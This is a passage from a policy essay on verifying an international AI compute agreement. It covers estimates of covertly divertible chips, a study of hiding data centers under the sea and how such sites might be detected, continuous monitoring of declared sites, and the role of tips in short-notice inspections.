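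The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that a Chinese effort begun a year before an agreement with the United States could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity without giving Washington unambiguous evidence of a violation. A reader quotes this estimate in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*. Commenters there also discuss a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, though one replies that this figure does not yet account for detection.

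These numbers are guesses about a future with far more chips than exist now, and the group calls its uncertainty substantial. But 1.5 million H100-equivalents could perform 10²⁴ operations in about half an hour, and 10²⁷ in less than three weeks if the sites could work together efficiently, so a seemingly negligible percentage could be enough to break any of the proposed ceilings.

### Data centers under the sea

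Some researchers have worried that a state might hide a cluster on the seabed, where satellites cannot see it and cold water removes the heat. Teague and colleagues examined whether 100,000 H100-equivalents could do a training run there. Such a cluster would need 150 to 200 megawatts, which existing undersea power cables could easily deliver. It would occupy about 75 to 100 sealed pods spread over a few hectares.

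The main obstacle is maintenance. Microsoft kept 864 servers underwater off Orkney for two years, and fewer than 1 percent failed, about an eighth of the usual rate on land, but nobody could repair those that did. Large training runs constantly need people to replug connectors and clean optical fibers. A state could instead install many spare parts and connections, but that would take a lot of money and time.

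A working underwater cluster would be hard to spot from above. Currents faster than about 0.17 meters a second would disperse its heat enough to keep any surface warming within natural variation. Listening devices might pick up the hum of the transformers from 5 to 20 kilometers away, but that range is mostly inside the host's territorial waters, and ships and wind farms hum at the same frequency. The best chance of detecting a cluster is during construction. Only about 60 ships in the world can lay undersea cables, and perhaps half or fewer can handle the power cables required. Analysts can track these ships and the few shipyards able to build the pods.

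Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheat would do better to hide a data center in a mine or an ordinary industrial building than under the sea, because technicians can reach the machines and deliveries attract no attention. Undersea sites are therefore less of a concern, but a data center hidden in a furniture warehouse remains one. The study also shows that a right to enter "any place" can be insufficient, since inspectors cannot walk into a sealed underwater pod. An agreement would need a separate clause to allow underwater drones or listening devices near the coast.

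### Continuous monitoring and short-notice visits

The case for continuous monitoring is very strong at declared data centers. No schedule of visits could catch a run that takes three and a half hours, and monthly checks, like the IAEA's on highly enriched uranium, would be far too slow. A permanent record also makes it possible to check a site without accusing anyone. Inspectors might visit only a few times a year to look for cables that bypass the recorders, check the seals and count some of the chips.

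Monitoring equipment works only while the host leaves it in place, though. Georgia Tech uses the nuclear inspectors' term "continuity of knowledge" for the unbroken chain of checks that inspectors lose when a host expels them or removes their seals and cameras, as Iran did at its centrifuge workshops. During a month-long gap, the operators of a large data center could complete many forbidden runs that inspectors could not reconstruct from the chips. An agreement that relied on recorders would need a rule for what happens when one loses its connection. The obvious rule is that the chips must stop until inspectors have restored the connection, and inspectors would have to enter quickly to confirm that the chips had stopped.

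Short-notice visits are also the only way to follow up a suspicion about a building without recorders. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes a similar division in nuclear safeguards: inspectors regularly measure and watch declared material but rely partly on tips from intelligence agencies to find secret plants. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* considers a forbidden run scattered across tens of thousands of small installations. Technicians would have to set up and maintain each one in person, and the organizers could never be sure that all of them would keep the secret. If one technician talked, the other side could ask for an inspection.

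MIRI would also allow inspections of randomly chosen places, but these would be unlikely to find a hidden site. If a country has 3,000 buildings that could hide a cluster and only one does, 20 random visits in a year have less than a 1 percent chance of finding it. Nearly all the value of visiting an undeclared site therefore comes from the tip that leads inspectors there. Random sampling works well inside a data center because a large violation leaves traces in many racks or records.

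Tips would often be wrong, so an agreement would need to allow enough visits to make up for the mistaken ones. Engineers cannot calculate the right number. War on the Rocks compares this to the 1963 dispute between American and Soviet negotiators over how many inspections a nuclear test ban required. Each side's number was a political judgment about how much uncertainty it could accept, and they never agreed. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that would have required inspectors.
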